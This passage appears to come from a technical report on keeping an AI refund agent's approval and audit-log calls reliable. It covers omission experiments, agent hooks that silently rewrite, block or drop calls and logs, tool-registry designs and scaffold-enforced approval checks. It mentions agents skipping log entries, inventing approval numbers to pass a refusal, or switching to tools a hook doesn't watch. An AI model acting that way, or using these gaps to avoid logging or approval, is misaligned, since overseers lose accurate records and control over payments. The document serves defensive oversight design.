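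The scaffold would carry out every call without checking it against the protocol, because enforcement outside the model would hide the omissions the researchers want to count. For each refund, they would record whether the agent called the right oversight tool, a lookalike or nothing. They would also compare the call the model wrote with the call the server received, so that they didn't mistake a misrouted call for an omitted one. The protocol should also require a lookup, such as `get_order`, that helps the agent decide on the refund. If crowding made the agent skip both the lookup and the log entry more often, the problem would be general, but if only the log entries fell, oversight calls would be especially vulnerable.

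Small omission rates call for many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two omission rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs roughly this many independent refunds:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise in omissions from 2% to 10% would take about 135 refunds per condition, and detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would take about 1,140. Seven conditions of 1,140 refunds, with each refund in its own conversation, come to about 8,000 refunds per model, slightly fewer than the 8,550 runs in *MANTRA*. A smaller set of long conversations, with 50 refunds each, would then show whether the omissions came singly, in streaks or all in a few runs.

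An easier first test could reuse the cabin-safety tasks, which Anand and colleagues have published along with their code. The tasks come with 148 tools, and some tasks check whether the agent notified the pilot and filed a report. Researchers could rerun the tasks with only the tools each one needs and compare how often the agent makes those two calls.

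## How third-party hooks alter tool calls and logs

A hook can change a tool call after the model has written it, so a record can be missing or false even if the agent made every required call. Many hooks come from third parties. When a developer enables a plugin in Claude Code, the plugin's hooks are added to the developer's own. A retailer that installs plugins for formatting, privacy and analytics may therefore have several sets of hooks acting on the same refund.

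Each scaffold has its own rules for hooks. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes the rules for Claude Code. OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* covers OpenClaw, an assistant that people run themselves and message through chat apps, and Nous Research's *Event Hooks* covers Hermes Agent, a similar assistant. These documents contain rules, warnings and notes on faults fixed in later versions. None of this evidence is experimental, so it shows which failures can happen but not how often. The rules apply to tools in general, so this section infers their effects on the retailer's refunds. Most of the resulting problems are configuration or compatibility faults, in which each hook works as its author intended.

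### What hooks can change

The simplest hooks observe a call and may log it. Others block the call, rewrite its arguments or pause it until a person approves. All of them take effect after the model has chosen which call to make. In the refund example, the model has already decided to pay €38 when a hook stops the payment, changes the amount or asks a manager to approve it.

Hooks can also influence what the model does next by changing what it reads. A Claude Code hook can add text to the context, replace a tool's result before the model sees it, or keep the agent from finishing and tell it what is left to do. Suppose a privacy hook mistakes the approval number "apr_902" for personal data and removes it from the result of `request_approval`. The manager has approved the refund, but the model never sees the number that `log_action` requires. It might skip the log entry or make up a number.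 Anthropic notes that telemetry captures the result before the hook changes it. An investigator who relied on telemetry would see a valid approval number and might wrongly blame the model for not using it.

When a hook blocks a tool call, Claude Code cancels the call and normally gives the model the hook's reason. The model may then try another tool that the hook doesn't cover.

### Which calls a hook covers

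Hooks usually select calls by tool name, so a hook can stop working when a name changes. In Claude Code, the server prefix turns `issue_refund` into `mcp__shop__issue_refund`. A pattern with only ordinary characters must equal the whole name, so neither `issue_refund` nor `mcp__shop` matches anything. The pattern `mcp__shop__.*` matches every tool on the shop server.

Suppose the retailer's developers later package the shop server in a plugin called `store`. The tool's name becomes `mcp__plugin_store_shop__issue_refund`, so a hook written for the old name no longer runs, and no error message appears. The agent can still issue refunds because the model gets the new name from its tool list.

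An OpenClaw hook can list the tools it runs on by exact name, without wildcards or the aliases that model providers use. A hook with no list runs on every tool. Exact names prevent accidental matches, but a hook with a list will miss any refund tool that the retailer adds later. Some OpenClaw tools also deliberately share a name. Calls to `exec` from its code mode carry an extra label, and a hook that checks only the name will treat them like any other `exec` call. Hermes runs plugin hooks before every tool call, and the plugin's author must write any filtering into the hook's code.

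A hook with the right name can still miss an attempted call, because Claude Code checks arguments before it runs any hooks. If the model tries to log a refund by calling `log_action` without the required `approval_id`, Claude Code rejects the call and runs neither the hooks for calls about to start nor those for failed calls. A record kept by hooks would then show no attempt to log the refund.

Claude Code runs the `PostToolUse` hook only after successful calls. If the payment service sends the money and then returns an error, a logger registered only for that hook records nothing. Errors trigger a separate hook, `PostToolUseFailure`, so the developer has to register the logger for both.

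Agents can also start subagents to handle part of a task. Claude Code runs hooks from settings files and plugins inside subagents too, and gives each hook the identity of the agent that made the call. But a hook defined in a subagent's own file runs only while that subagent is running. If the retailer put its approval check in a refund subagent's file, a refund that the main agent issued directly would not trigger it.

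Hermes gives tool hooks a conversation number that a subagent shares with the agent that started it, which implies that the hooks cover both. OpenClaw's guide to tool policies has no rule for subagents. Its sample policy checks calls from one named agent and allows calls from any other, so it would miss a subagent that ran under a different name.

Coverage can also depend on where the agent runs. Some Hermes hooks run only when people reach the agent through a messaging service such as Slack, so a logger built on one would miss everything staff did from the command line. In Claude Code, cloud sessions don't read the personal settings file on a developer's computer, so hooks in that file don't run there. An administrator can restrict Claude Code to centrally managed hooks. This keeps out untrusted code, but it would also switch off a logging hook that the refund team kept in its project settings.

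### When several hooks act on one call

In all three scaffolds, a block from one hook is normally enough to stop a tool call. Claude Code runs the matching hooks in parallel and applies the most restrictive decision. From most to least restrictive, the possible decisions are to deny the call, pause it for another program to resume, ask the user, or allow it. OpenClaw runs its hooks one at a time, and those with higher priority numbers go first, according to its *Hook reference*. In Hermes, a block overrides a request for approval regardless of which hook ran first.

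Mods are plugins that run inside Claude Code's own process. According to Anthropic, a mod can approve a call that a hook blocked if the machine has no centrally managed settings and the session doesn't use a login for a company plan. A refund agent that uses an API key and runs on a server without managed settings could meet both conditions.

Scaffolds also differ in how they log blocked calls. Claude Code lets every matching hook finish before combining their decisions. In Anthropic's example, one hook logs a command to delete files while another blocks it, so the log contains a command that never ran. An auditor who used such a log to count completed refunds would include blocked ones. In OpenClaw, a block prevents lower-priority hooks from running, so a logger records the attempt only if it runs before the blocking hook.

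### A log entry for €38 and a payment of €43

A hook that rewrites a call's arguments can make a log wrong even when the call succeeds and every hook works as designed. In OpenClaw, each hook receives a copy of the original call, without earlier hooks' changes. If several hooks return new arguments, the last set takes effect.

Suppose the retailer's agent runs on OpenClaw with three plugins. One keeps an audit log, another adds a country prefix to order numbers, and the third adds a €5 goodwill credit when an item arrived broken. The model calls `issue_refund` for order 4417 and €38, and each plugin that changes the call returns a full set of arguments:

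| Priority | Plugin | Arguments it receives | Arguments it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Audit log | 4417, €38 | None; it writes what it received to the log |
| 50 | Order-number formatter | 4417, €38 | EU-4417, €38 |
| 10 | Goodwill credit | 4417, €38 | 4417, €43 |

The tool runs with order 4417 and €43, but the log records €38. The order number also lacks its country prefix, because the goodwill plugin started from the original number. Running the audit plugin last would not help, since it would still receive the original call.

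The first hook to request approval freezes the arguments chosen so far, and later hooks can block the call but not change it. If an approval plugin ran between the formatter and the goodwill plugin, the manager would approve a €38 refund on order EU-4417, and the goodwill credit would not apply.

If the approval plugin ran last, it would freeze the €43 refund. But it too would have received only the original call, so if it built its question from those arguments, it would request the manager's approval for €38. A sample OpenClaw plugin builds its question this way, copying the search query from the call it received. Unless the approval screen also showed the frozen arguments, the manager would approve €38 and the shop would pay €43.

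The same plugins would produce different refunds in the other scaffolds. Hermes combines the changes and uses the later hook's value only when two hooks change the same argument. If each plugin returned just the argument it wanted to change, the tool would run with EU-4417 and €43. The log could still be wrong, because Hermes describes the arguments it gives to hooks as those the model passed. The sample audit hook from Nous Research also keeps only the first 200 characters of the arguments, which could cut off the approval number in a `log_action` call with a long order reference or note.

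When several hooks rewrite the same tool's arguments, Claude Code replaces the whole set instead of merging the versions. In practice, it may use the version from the last hook to finish, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee which version is used and advises against letting more than one hook rewrite the same tool's arguments. The retailer might pay €38 on order EU-4417 one day and €43 on order 4417 the next, even with the same plugins and settings.

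A rewrite can also block a log entry. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews calls in place of the user. If a hook changes a call after that review without returning a permission decision, Claude Code may deny the call. Anthropic exempts some changes to shell and file-editing calls, but not changes to calls to MCP tools such as `log_action`. The privacy hook that removes order numbers might therefore cause Claude Code to refuse a log entry. The refund would then go unlogged unless the model sent the changed call again for review.

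Some OpenClaw hooks can edit or drop a message before OpenClaw saves it to the agent's transcript, but they don't change the tool call or stop it from running. A plugin that dropped long messages to save space could leave a refund out of the transcript even though the customer had received the money. Unlike the hooks that rewrite calls, each of these hooks receives the previous hook's version. They also have to return their result immediately. If a plugin's author writes one as an asynchronous function, OpenClaw ignores the result and gives a warning, so a privacy plugin could fail to remove a customer's details from the transcript.

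### Errors, timeouts and interruptions

Whether a call goes ahead after a hook fails depends on the scaffold and the type of hook. The table includes the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building other applications on Claude Code:

| Hook that runs before a call | If it crashes | If it times out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, shell command or web request | Call proceeds by default | Call proceeds by default |
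| Claude Code, MCP tool | Call proceeds | Call proceeds |
| Agent SDK, callback function | Call proceeds by default | Scaffold blocks the call |
| Hermes, plugin function | Scaffold blocks the call | Scaffold blocks the call |

In Claude Code and the Agent SDK, a call that proceeds still goes through the ordinary permission checks, which may stop it. But if those checks allow refunds, a misspelled file path is enough to disable the retailer's approval hook. Programs conventionally return exit code 1 when they fail, but Claude Code blocks a call only when a script returns exit code 2 or a structured denial. A developer whose script returned 1 for unapproved refunds would see an error notice and might assume that the script had stopped the payment.

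Developers can now set Claude Code to block a tool call when a shell or web hook fails, and the Agent SDK has a similar setting for crashes. The Claude Code setting requires version 2.1.295 or later and has no effect on hooks that run in the background. On Windows computers without the Git Bash shell, a failed shell hook can block the call even without the setting. The same project could therefore block a refund on one employee's computer and allow it on another's.

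A hook that calls an MCP tool has no such setting. If the retailer used one to call `log_action` and the oversight server was disconnected, Claude Code would report an error and continue. If the server was connected but returned an error without the error flag, Claude Code would treat the hook as successful.

Blocking a call when a hook fails is safer for refunds but can be harmful for logging. Suppose a third-party Hermes plugin expects every call to contain a file path and crashes when one doesn't. The crash would block `issue_refund`, which delays the refund but causes no unapproved payment. If the plugin instead crashed only on calls containing an approval number, the refund would go through but Hermes would block the log entry, and retrying would cause the same crash. Hermes applies the opposite rule to hooks that run after a call, so if a logger there hangs, Hermes skips it and continues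 without the entry.

OpenClaw always denies a call if nobody answers the approval request. For other timeouts it applies the hook's failure policy, but the project cautions that this doesn't cancel the hook or its side effects. A slow logger could therefore write its entry after the agent has continued, which might put the entries out of order. The project also warns developers not to treat hooks as a durable event queue, so a logger may be unable to recover an event it missed.

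Interruptions can leave an agent's action unlogged. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels any hooks still processing a completed call, but it can't undo the call. Claude Code also kills hooks still running in the background when a session without a user interface ends. If one of those hooks was logging a refund the agent had just issued, the log entry could be lost. Anthropic warns in its Agent SDK guide that hooks may also fail to run when an agent reaches its turn limit.

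Some faults of this kind now affect only older versions. Before version 2.1.208, an Agent SDK call could go ahead if someone interrupted the agent while a hook that could block the call was still running. Before version 2.1.319, Claude Code skipped the hooks that run after a completed call if the user had interrupted the turn with a message. A retailer whose logger ran after `issue_refund` could have lost log entries whenever staff interrupted the agent during a refund.

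### Text that hooks add to the model's context

A hook can remind the model to log a refund, but the model may not act on the reminder. Anthropic advises developers to phrase added text as facts, because text that looks like a system command can trigger Claude's defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Claude may show the text to the user instead of following it. By this advice, "This shop records every refund in the audit log" should work better than "SYSTEM: call `log_action` now".

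This account is credible because it comes from the model's developer, but Anthropic gives no figures. It also concerns wording, so it doesn't show that models give less weight to everything a hook adds. Warnings attached to tool results barely helped in the experiment on silent API failures, but the researchers did not compare them with the same words in the agent's instructions. A controlled test for oversight would put the same reminder in the instructions, the user's message or a hook, word it as a fact or a command, and count the log entries in each case.

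A reminder can also fail because it arrives too late. When a Claude Code hook adds text before a tool call runs, the model doesn't read that text until it gets the call's result. If a hook on `issue_refund` added "Refunds require a manager's approval", the model would read it after the refund had gone through. The reminder could still prompt the model to log the refund, since logging comes afterward anyway. A reminder from a background hook arrives even later, on the next turn of the conversation, after the agent has answered the customer.

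Small formatting mistakes can keep a hook's reminder from reaching the model. If a hook that runs before a tool call prints its reminder as plain text, Claude Code sends it to a debugging log. If the hook puts the reminder in the wrong part of its structured output, Anthropic warns that Claude Code ignores it without reporting an error. When one hook adds more than 10,000 characters, Claude Code saves the text to a file and gives the model the file's location and a preview of up to 2,000 characters. The model isn't told to open the file, so it might miss a logging rule at the end of a long policy.

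In Hermes, each plugin can also add a permanent section of up to 4,000 characters to the model's instructions, but all the sections together, including their headings, can't exceed 8,000. Hermes leaves out a section that would take the total over that limit, logs a warning and continues. If the retailer's logging rule is in one of those sections, installing another plugin with a long section could cause Hermes to leave the rule out of the instructions in new conversations.

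## Registry designs that keep oversight tools identifiable and visible

The retailer can prevent some of these failures before the agent talks to a customer by controlling the tool list that its scaffold builds. The list has to let the software route every call correctly and let the model find the right logging tool. Researchers have tested a few designs on agents, though not with oversight tools. The others are recommendations or product features that nobody appears to have tested on agents.

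### Four ways to handle a duplicate name

A scaffold can refuse to start when two servers offer a tool under the same name, as n8n does. If the analytics vendor adds its own `log_action`, the refund agent stops until someone renames or removes one of the two tools. This prevents log entries from going to the wrong server, but it also halts refunds until the conflict is fixed. Microsoft counted 775 tools with colliding names, which suggests that a company with many servers would eventually have this problem. Servers can also add tools after startup, so the scaffold has to repeat the check whenever it fetches a new tool list.

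The error message should name both tools and both servers. *Responses API returns 500 when combining `tool_search` + `web_search`*, a user's report, describes a less helpful error. Requests to OpenAI that used tool search and the built-in web search failed with a general server error if they also included a deferred function named `web`. Renaming the function solved the problem, but the error didn't indicate that the name was the cause.

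Adding the server's name to each tool's name lets both servers stay connected. Claude Code would show the model `mcp__oversight__log_action` and `mcp__analytics__log_action`. The prefix should come from the client's own configuration. The Model Context Protocol warns against relying on the name a server reports for itself, because two servers may report the same one. The retailer's live oversight server and its test copy probably would, since they run the same code. The client also has to use the prefix when it routes the call, which Cursor apparently failed to do.

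Even when tool names have prefixes, the model still has to choose between two logging tools. Nick Carter's *The Research*, a developer's page about tool collisions, describes a user who says "remember this" to an agent that has `mcp__localbrain__capture_thought` and `mcp__intentpad__capture_note`. Software can tell the two apart, but the model has to guess which notebook the user means. It may pick the tool with better documentation, as usually happened when Wang and colleagues had equivalent servers compete.

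The retailer can settle the choice by putting the full name, `mcp__oversight__log_action`, in its protocol, but it then has to update the protocol whenever the prefix changes. For example, if someone imports a server named `oversight` from Claude Desktop and Claude Code already has one with that name, the imported server becomes `oversight_1`.

A registry can also reserve a name for one server. According to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*, Claude Code reserves the names of its built-in servers, such as `computer-use`. It skips any other server configured under a reserved name and shows a warning. The list of reserved names did not include `Claude Browser` until version 2.1.205, so before then a user's own server could register under that name.

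Anthropic's list covers server names, so a retailer that wants to reserve the tool names `request_approval` and `log_action` would probably have to add the rule to its own scaffold or gateway. If a vendor then added a tool with the same name, the agent could keep running with the official one. Reserving every name that begins with `log_` would also block `log_event`, but it would block a harmless `log_in` too.

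A client can also route by a unique identifier. It gives every connection an identifier and keeps a table that links each name it shows the model to a connection and the tool's original name. This sketch combines the table with a prefix, two reserved names and a duplicate check:

```python
RESERVED = {"request_approval", "log_action"}
routes = {}

for conn in connections:                    # one per configured server
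    for tool in conn.list_tools():
        if tool.name in RESERVED and conn.id != "oversight":
            warn(conn.id, tool.name)        # leave the duplicate out
            continue
        shown = f"{conn.id}__{tool.name}"   # the name the model sees
        if shown in routes:
            raise DuplicateTool(shown)
        routes[shown] = (conn, tool.name)

def call(shown, arguments):
    conn, name = routes[shown]
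    return conn.call_tool(name, arguments)
```

The duplicate check matters even with prefixes, because different pairs of server and tool names can join into the same string, as they can in Cursor's naming scheme.

An identifier leads to the right oversight tool only if it is configured with the right address. People can define a Claude Code server in several places, and Claude Code shows a warning if two definitions share a name but have different addresses. The definition it loads can differ between projects. If one project's `oversight` entry pointed to the test copy, the client would send every approval request there, even though its routing table contained no error.

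The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Two tools named `log_action` | A vendor's `log_event` | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start | The agent never runs with both | No protection | A new server can stop all refunds |
| Prefix the server's name | The client can route correctly, but the model must choose | No protection | Instructions and hooks need the full name |
| Reserve the name | The model sees only the official tool | No protection unless the rule covers that name too | Someone has to maintain the list |
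| Route by unique identifier | Calls go to the server the model chose | No protection | The model still needs distinct names |

No published study seems to have compared these designs on agents. This hardly matters for routing, which the retailer can test without a model by sending a marked entry under each name the model would see and checking which database receives it. But only a test with a model can show whether a prefix helps it choose the right logger.

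### What the current MCP specification requires

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), tool lists no longer vary by connection as of the July 2026 revision. Under the specification, a server's list "MUST NOT vary per-connection or as a side effect of other requests" on that connection, but it may change over time and may depend on the authorisation that accompanies the request. A server can therefore still offer different tools to agents with different credentials.

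The rule accompanies the removal of sessions from the protocol. According to Model Context Protocol, any copy of a server should now be able to answer any request, so a server can't rely on what happened earlier on a connection. For example, it can't hide its refund tool until the agent has called an approval tool on the same connection. A client could still do this, because the rule applies only to what servers return, not to what clients show the model. Clients also have to do the filtering if a refund agent and a marketing agent share credentials, since the shop server must then give both the same list of tools.

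The naming rules are weaker. Names should be unique within a server, and a client that combines several servers should have a way to tell duplicates apart, such as a prefix. The previous revision, from November 2025, included only the first recommendation. Because both are recommendations, a client that mixes up two `log_action` tools can still conform to the protocol. Names should also be case-sensitive, so a simple duplicate check would accept `Log_Action` alongside `log_action`.

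An oversight tool can disappear from the tool list without any call failing. Suppose the retailer renews the refund agent's access token and forgets to include the permission for audit entries. The oversight server could then correctly return a list without `log_action`.

A mistake in the tool's definition can have the same effect. MCP lets developers copy selected arguments into HTTP headers for gateways to read, but not arguments of type `number`. A client that connects over HTTP must leave out any tool that breaks this rule, but is only advised to log a warning. The `amount` argument in the retailer's `log_action` is a `number`, so if a developer marked it for copying to let a gateway flag large refunds, the agent would lose its logging tool.

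*Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) classifies reported faults, including 16 issues in which servers registered tools incorrectly and 3 in which clients failed to show correctly registered tools. The retailer's scaffold should therefore check for missing tools as well as duplicates. If `request_approval` or `log_action` is missing, the scaffold could hold all refunds until someone finds out why.

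### Keeping the two oversight tools loaded

A tool can be on the client's list and still be mostly hidden from the model. With Claude Code's default settings, the model starts a session with the names of the MCP tools and the servers' instructions, but not the tools' descriptions. For example, it would receive the name `mcp__oversight__log_action` but not a description such as "Call after every refund".

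Anthropic's *Scale to many tools with tool search*, a guide to the Agent SDK, explains that a search loads up to five tools by default. These tools stay in the context until the software condenses that part of the conversation, and then the agent has to search for them again. In a long conversation, an agent could therefore log an early refund but no longer have the logging tool's definition when it issues a later refund.

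The main clients differ in their defaults, but most have a way to exempt selected tools:

| Client or interface | On-demand loading | How to keep a tool loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | On by default for MCP tools | Set `alwaysLoad` for its server, or have the server mark the tool |
| Copilot CLI | On by default above about 30 tools, with supported models | Set `deferTools` to `never` for its server, or name the tool in a custom agent |
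| Claude API | Developer turns it on | Leave the tool's `defer_loading` setting off |
| OpenAI API | Developer turns it on | Leave the tool's `defer_loading` setting off |
| Hermes Agent | User turns it on | Core built-in tools stay loaded; MCP tools can be deferred |

The details come from Anthropic, GitHub's guide to tool search, OpenAI and Nous Research.

With Claude's API, the retailer could configure the refund agent's list as follows. The syntax follows an example from Unified.to, a company that offers MCP tools for business software:

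```json
"tools": [
  {"type": "tool_search_tool_bm25_20251119",
   "name": "tool_search_tool_bm25"},

  {"type": "mcp_toolset", "mcp_server_name": "oversight",
   "default_config": {"defer_loading": true},
   "configs": {
     "request_approval": {"defer_loading": false},
     "log_action": {"defer_loading": false}
   }},

  {"type": "mcp_toolset", "mcp_server_name": "shop",
   "default_config": {"defer_loading": true}}
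]
```

The model starts with three tool definitions in its context: the search tool, `request_approval` and `log_action`. It has to search for every other tool, including `issue_refund`. The analytics server isn't on the list, so `log_event` doesn't appear in the search results. Keeping the two oversight tools loaded would take roughly 400 to 800 tokens, based on Anthropic's estimate that 50 tools can take up 10,000 to 20,000.

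In Claude Code, `alwaysLoad` makes startup wait up to five seconds for the server to connect. A slow oversight server might still not be connected by the agent's first prompt, which is another reason to check the list before allowing refunds. Servers can also mark their own tools as always loaded. An analytics vendor could therefore load `log_event` into the model's context in every session, whatever the retailer had decided about its own tools.

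Anthropic's *Tool search tool* recommends keeping the three to five most frequently used tools loaded. Frequency of use is a sensible criterion for ordinary tools but a poor one for oversight tools. A retailer's agent that mostly answers questions about deliveries may need `request_approval` only once a week, but the retailer still needs the agent to find it then.

The tests on agents evaluated on-demand loading in general. In Anthropic's evaluation, reported in Cyrus' *What is MCP Tool Search?*, on-demand loading raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. OpenAI tested it on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks and found 47% lower token use with no loss of accuracy, according to Daniel Vaughan's *GPT-5.4 Computer Use and Tool Search in Codex CLI* (2026). Both companies were testing their own products. In the experiments on PlanBench-XL and *ComplexMCP*, searches often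 missed necessary tools.

No one appears to have published a test of a design that keeps oversight tools loaded and has the agent search for the rest. This design should prevent omissions caused by failed searches, but the agent may still choose not to call an oversight tool.

### What better descriptions achieve

The model depends on a tool's description whether the tool is always loaded or found by a search. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, examined the descriptions of 856 tools on 103 servers. Three small language models scored each description from 1 to 5 on six points, such as whether it explains the tool's purpose, when to use it and what it can't do. An average below 3 on any point counted as a defect.

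By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. About 90% didn't state the tool's limits, 89% gave too little guidance on when to use it, and 56% didn't explain its purpose clearly. PayPal's entire description of `create_invoice` was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Official servers did no better than community ones. The standard is demanding because it calls for examples and at least three or four sentences, so a defect doesn't necessarily make a tool unusable.

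The researchers then had GPT-4.1 mini write fuller descriptions for the tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks such as financial analysis and finding places on a map. Four models attempted the tasks:

| Model | Success, original descriptions | Success, fuller descriptions | Steps per task, original | Steps per task, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.18% | 29.44% | 5.24 | 8.08 |
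| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 19.91% | 25.97% | 7.78 | 14.06 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.68% | 25.25% | 7.33 | 14.79 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 15.58% | 21.21% | 9.46 | 6.97 |

The median gain in success was 5.85 percentage points and the median increase in steps was 67.46%, but results varied widely between models. GLM-4.5 took twice as many steps for almost no gain, while Qwen3-Next took fewer steps and succeeded more often. Qwen3-Next had received shorter tool descriptions than the others, without examples or explanations of the arguments, because its context was smaller. In further tests, shorter descriptions often worked as well as full ones, and leaving out the examples did no measurable harm.

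Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area. Two of those drops were in web search, where Hasan and colleagues had replaced the search server used for the original scores, so the descriptions may not have caused them. The four models are no longer current, and no task tested an oversight tool.

The extra steps could be a problem for logging in particular. Some agents in the study met most of a task's requirements but ran out of permitted steps before finishing. A refund agent with a similar limit would be most likely to lose its last required call, which is `log_action`. The retailer could therefore write fuller descriptions for its oversight tools and keep those of ordinary tools short. For `log_action`, it might use this:

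> Record a refund in the company's audit log. Call this tool once after every refund, before replying to the customer. Analytics tools do not write to this log. This tool requires the `approval_id` returned by `request_approval`.

This wording states the purpose first, which keeps it from being lost when Claude Code cuts descriptions off at 2 KB. Partee recommends starting with an action verb and staying under 600 words, but a description near that length would exceed Claude Code's limit. Partee's advice comes from practice, not a test. The closest test of wording like this is davimperiald's small trial with messaging tools, in which clearer descriptions seemed to help.

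### Removing tools the agent's role does not need

The surest way to stop the refund agent from calling `log_event` is to remove that tool. No prefix or description is then needed to prevent the call, and a search can't return the tool. Likewise, removing a general payments tool would stop the agent from using it to issue refunds that a hook watching only `issue_refund` wouldn't detect.

Several systems already let administrators limit the tools an agent sees by role. The Agentic AI Foundation describes how GitHub's agentic workflows use a list at the gateway to control which tools an agent can see, while a separate job with its own permissions handles anything that writes data. Anthropic lets organisations block individual tools on connectors from claude.ai, so Claude never sees them. The MCP rule on authorisation allows a server to do the same by giving each role its own credentials.

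The evidence from agents supports pruning tools but also shows the risks. Distractor tools lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's success in *SOP-Bench*, but in Zhang's AppWorld test the agent nearly always failed when it lacked a required tool. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, also found that tools could raise accuracy on tasks they didn't directly help with. The researchers suggest that the tools helped the model rule out unsuitable approaches, though this is an interpretation of the scores.

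A refund agent without a tool for exchanges might simply pass the customer to a colleague. It might also refund the mug and tell the customer to order another, which would follow the logging protocol but make the customer lose a discount that has since ended. The retailer should test a shortened list on real requests, including rare ones, before relying on it. If the company needs a tool's function but the model doesn't need to decide when to use it, other software can run it automatically. For example, the shop server could send the analytics event after each refund, so the analytics team would still get its data if `log_event` were removed from the agent's list.

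Usage records can help identify tools an agent doesn't need, but they can mislead for oversight tools. If the agent has been skipping `log_action`, the tool will look little used, and an automatic clean-up would remove it. The retailer needs to exempt its oversight tools from any automatic clean-up and treat low usage of them as a reason to compare the audit log with the refunds.

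## Scaffold designs that enforce logging and approval

Even with a well-maintained tool list, the model can finish a refund without calling `log_action`. The retailer can prevent unlogged refunds by moving logging and approval into its scaffold or gateway. The agent's tool calls already pass through that software, so it can write a log entry or require approval every time, even if the model skips those steps.

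In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) find several names in recent research for the same idea, that agents are safer when software enforces boundaries than when a prompt merely states them. Their survey doesn't measure the effect on logging, but a measurement is hardly necessary, because the model can't omit a logging call if the software makes it instead.

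### Complete mediation

The underlying principle is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It covers start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal use, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also advise scepticism about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the person's authority may have changed since.

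For the retailer, complete mediation means checking that a manager approved every refund, including those that a subagent issues or that the scaffold retries after a crash. It is also a reason not to offer a button that approves all refunds for the rest of a conversation, because a manager who pressed it for a €38 refund would also have approved a later one of €380.

Another of the eight principles is to list what a system permits instead of what it forbids. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed because it tends to let something through. The sample approval hook in Strands Agents' *Lesson 5*, a tutorial for an agent-building toolkit, works by prohibition, requiring a person's approval before `delete_file` runs but not before any other tool does. A similar hook on `issue_refund`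 would let a vendor's new `create_credit_note` tool run without approval. A gateway that listed the tools needing no approval, such as `get_order`, would hold calls to the new tool until someone had classified it.

### Three versions of the refund

The first version is the retailer's current set-up, in which only the agent's instructions require the calls to `request_approval` and `log_action`.

In the second, the scaffold logs every call. This sketch shows the function that sends calls to the servers:

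```python
def run_tool(case_id, call):
    sent, refusal = apply_hooks(call)      # hooks may rewrite or block
    record = {"case": case_id, "server": call.server, "tool": call.tool,
              "written": call.args, "sent": sent}
    if refusal:
        log.append("blocked", record, refusal)
        return tool_error(refusal)
    log.append("started", record)          # if this fails, nothing runs
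    try:
        result = servers[call.server].call_tool(call.tool, sent)
    except Exception as error:
        log.append("failed", record, error)
        raise
    log.append("finished", record, result)
    return result
```

In the third, the refund tool itself refuses to pay without a valid approval for that order and that exact amount:

```python
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, approval_id):
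    approval = approvals.find(approval_id)
    if approval is None or approval.status != "approved":
        raise Refused("Call request_approval first.")
    if (approval.order_id, approval.amount) != (order_id, amount):
        raise Refused("This approval is for another order or amount.")
    if not approvals.mark_used(approval_id):    # succeeds only once
        raise Refused("This approval has already been used.")
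    return payments.refund(order_id, amount)
```

An omission has different consequences in each:

| Version | Model never requests approval | Model never calls `log_action` |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | The shop pays without approval | The audit log lacks the refund |
| Scaffold logs every call | The shop pays without approval, but the log shows a refund with no approval before it | The log still contains the refund |
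| Refund tool checks approval | The tool refuses and the shop pays nothing | The audit log lacks the refund |

The retailer needs both the second and third versions, because automatic logging doesn't stop an unapproved payment and the approval check doesn't write a log. With both in place, skipping approval results in one failed call and a short delay. The error message also includes the next step. In *ComplexMCP*, a similar message led Gemini 3 Flash to request the trading password it had skipped.

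A model might invent an approval number to get past the refusal, so the tool looks the number up instead of just requiring one. The agent also must not be able to approve its own request. `request_approval` should only create a pending entry, and only the manager should be able to change its status, from their own screen. Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box, which takes two keys.

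### Why the approval names one order and one amount

Suppose the manager approves a €38 refund and a goodwill plugin then raises it to €43. The refund tool rejects the request because the amount doesn't match the approval. It can catch the change because it runs on the shop server, after every hook in the scaffold has finished. The customer has to wait, but the shop doesn't pay an unapproved amount.

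*The best thing I did for my agents* (Saxton, 2026) describes a working tool of this kind that lets an agent update software on a home server. The tool takes the name of a service and the version Saxton approved, checks which version is now available, and refuses to update if the version has changed. Without this check, the agent could install a version that Saxton hadn't approved. Similarly, a colleague might refund order 4417 by hand while the agent is waiting, so `issue_refund` should also reread the order before paying.

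Saxton also found a flaw in an early version of a related check. The list of services the agent must not touch contained only names, but the server also accepted ID numbers, so a request using an ID would have passed the check. The solution was to convert whatever the model supplied into the standard name before checking the list. The refund tool should likewise treat "4417" and "EU-4417" as the same order. These checks require an extra read before each change, an extra lookup, and a rerun of the test suite whenever the list changes.

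Many toolkits offer a built-in pause for approval, but it protects less than a check inside the refund tool. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six toolkits with small programs that involved no model. Five of them, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, could pause before an action, but the pause delayed only its own branch of the work. If a model called `request_approval` and `issue_refund` in the same turn, the refund could go through while the manager was still reading the request, and a rejection would come too late to stop it. The check inside the refund tool described above would block the refund because no approval would exist yet.

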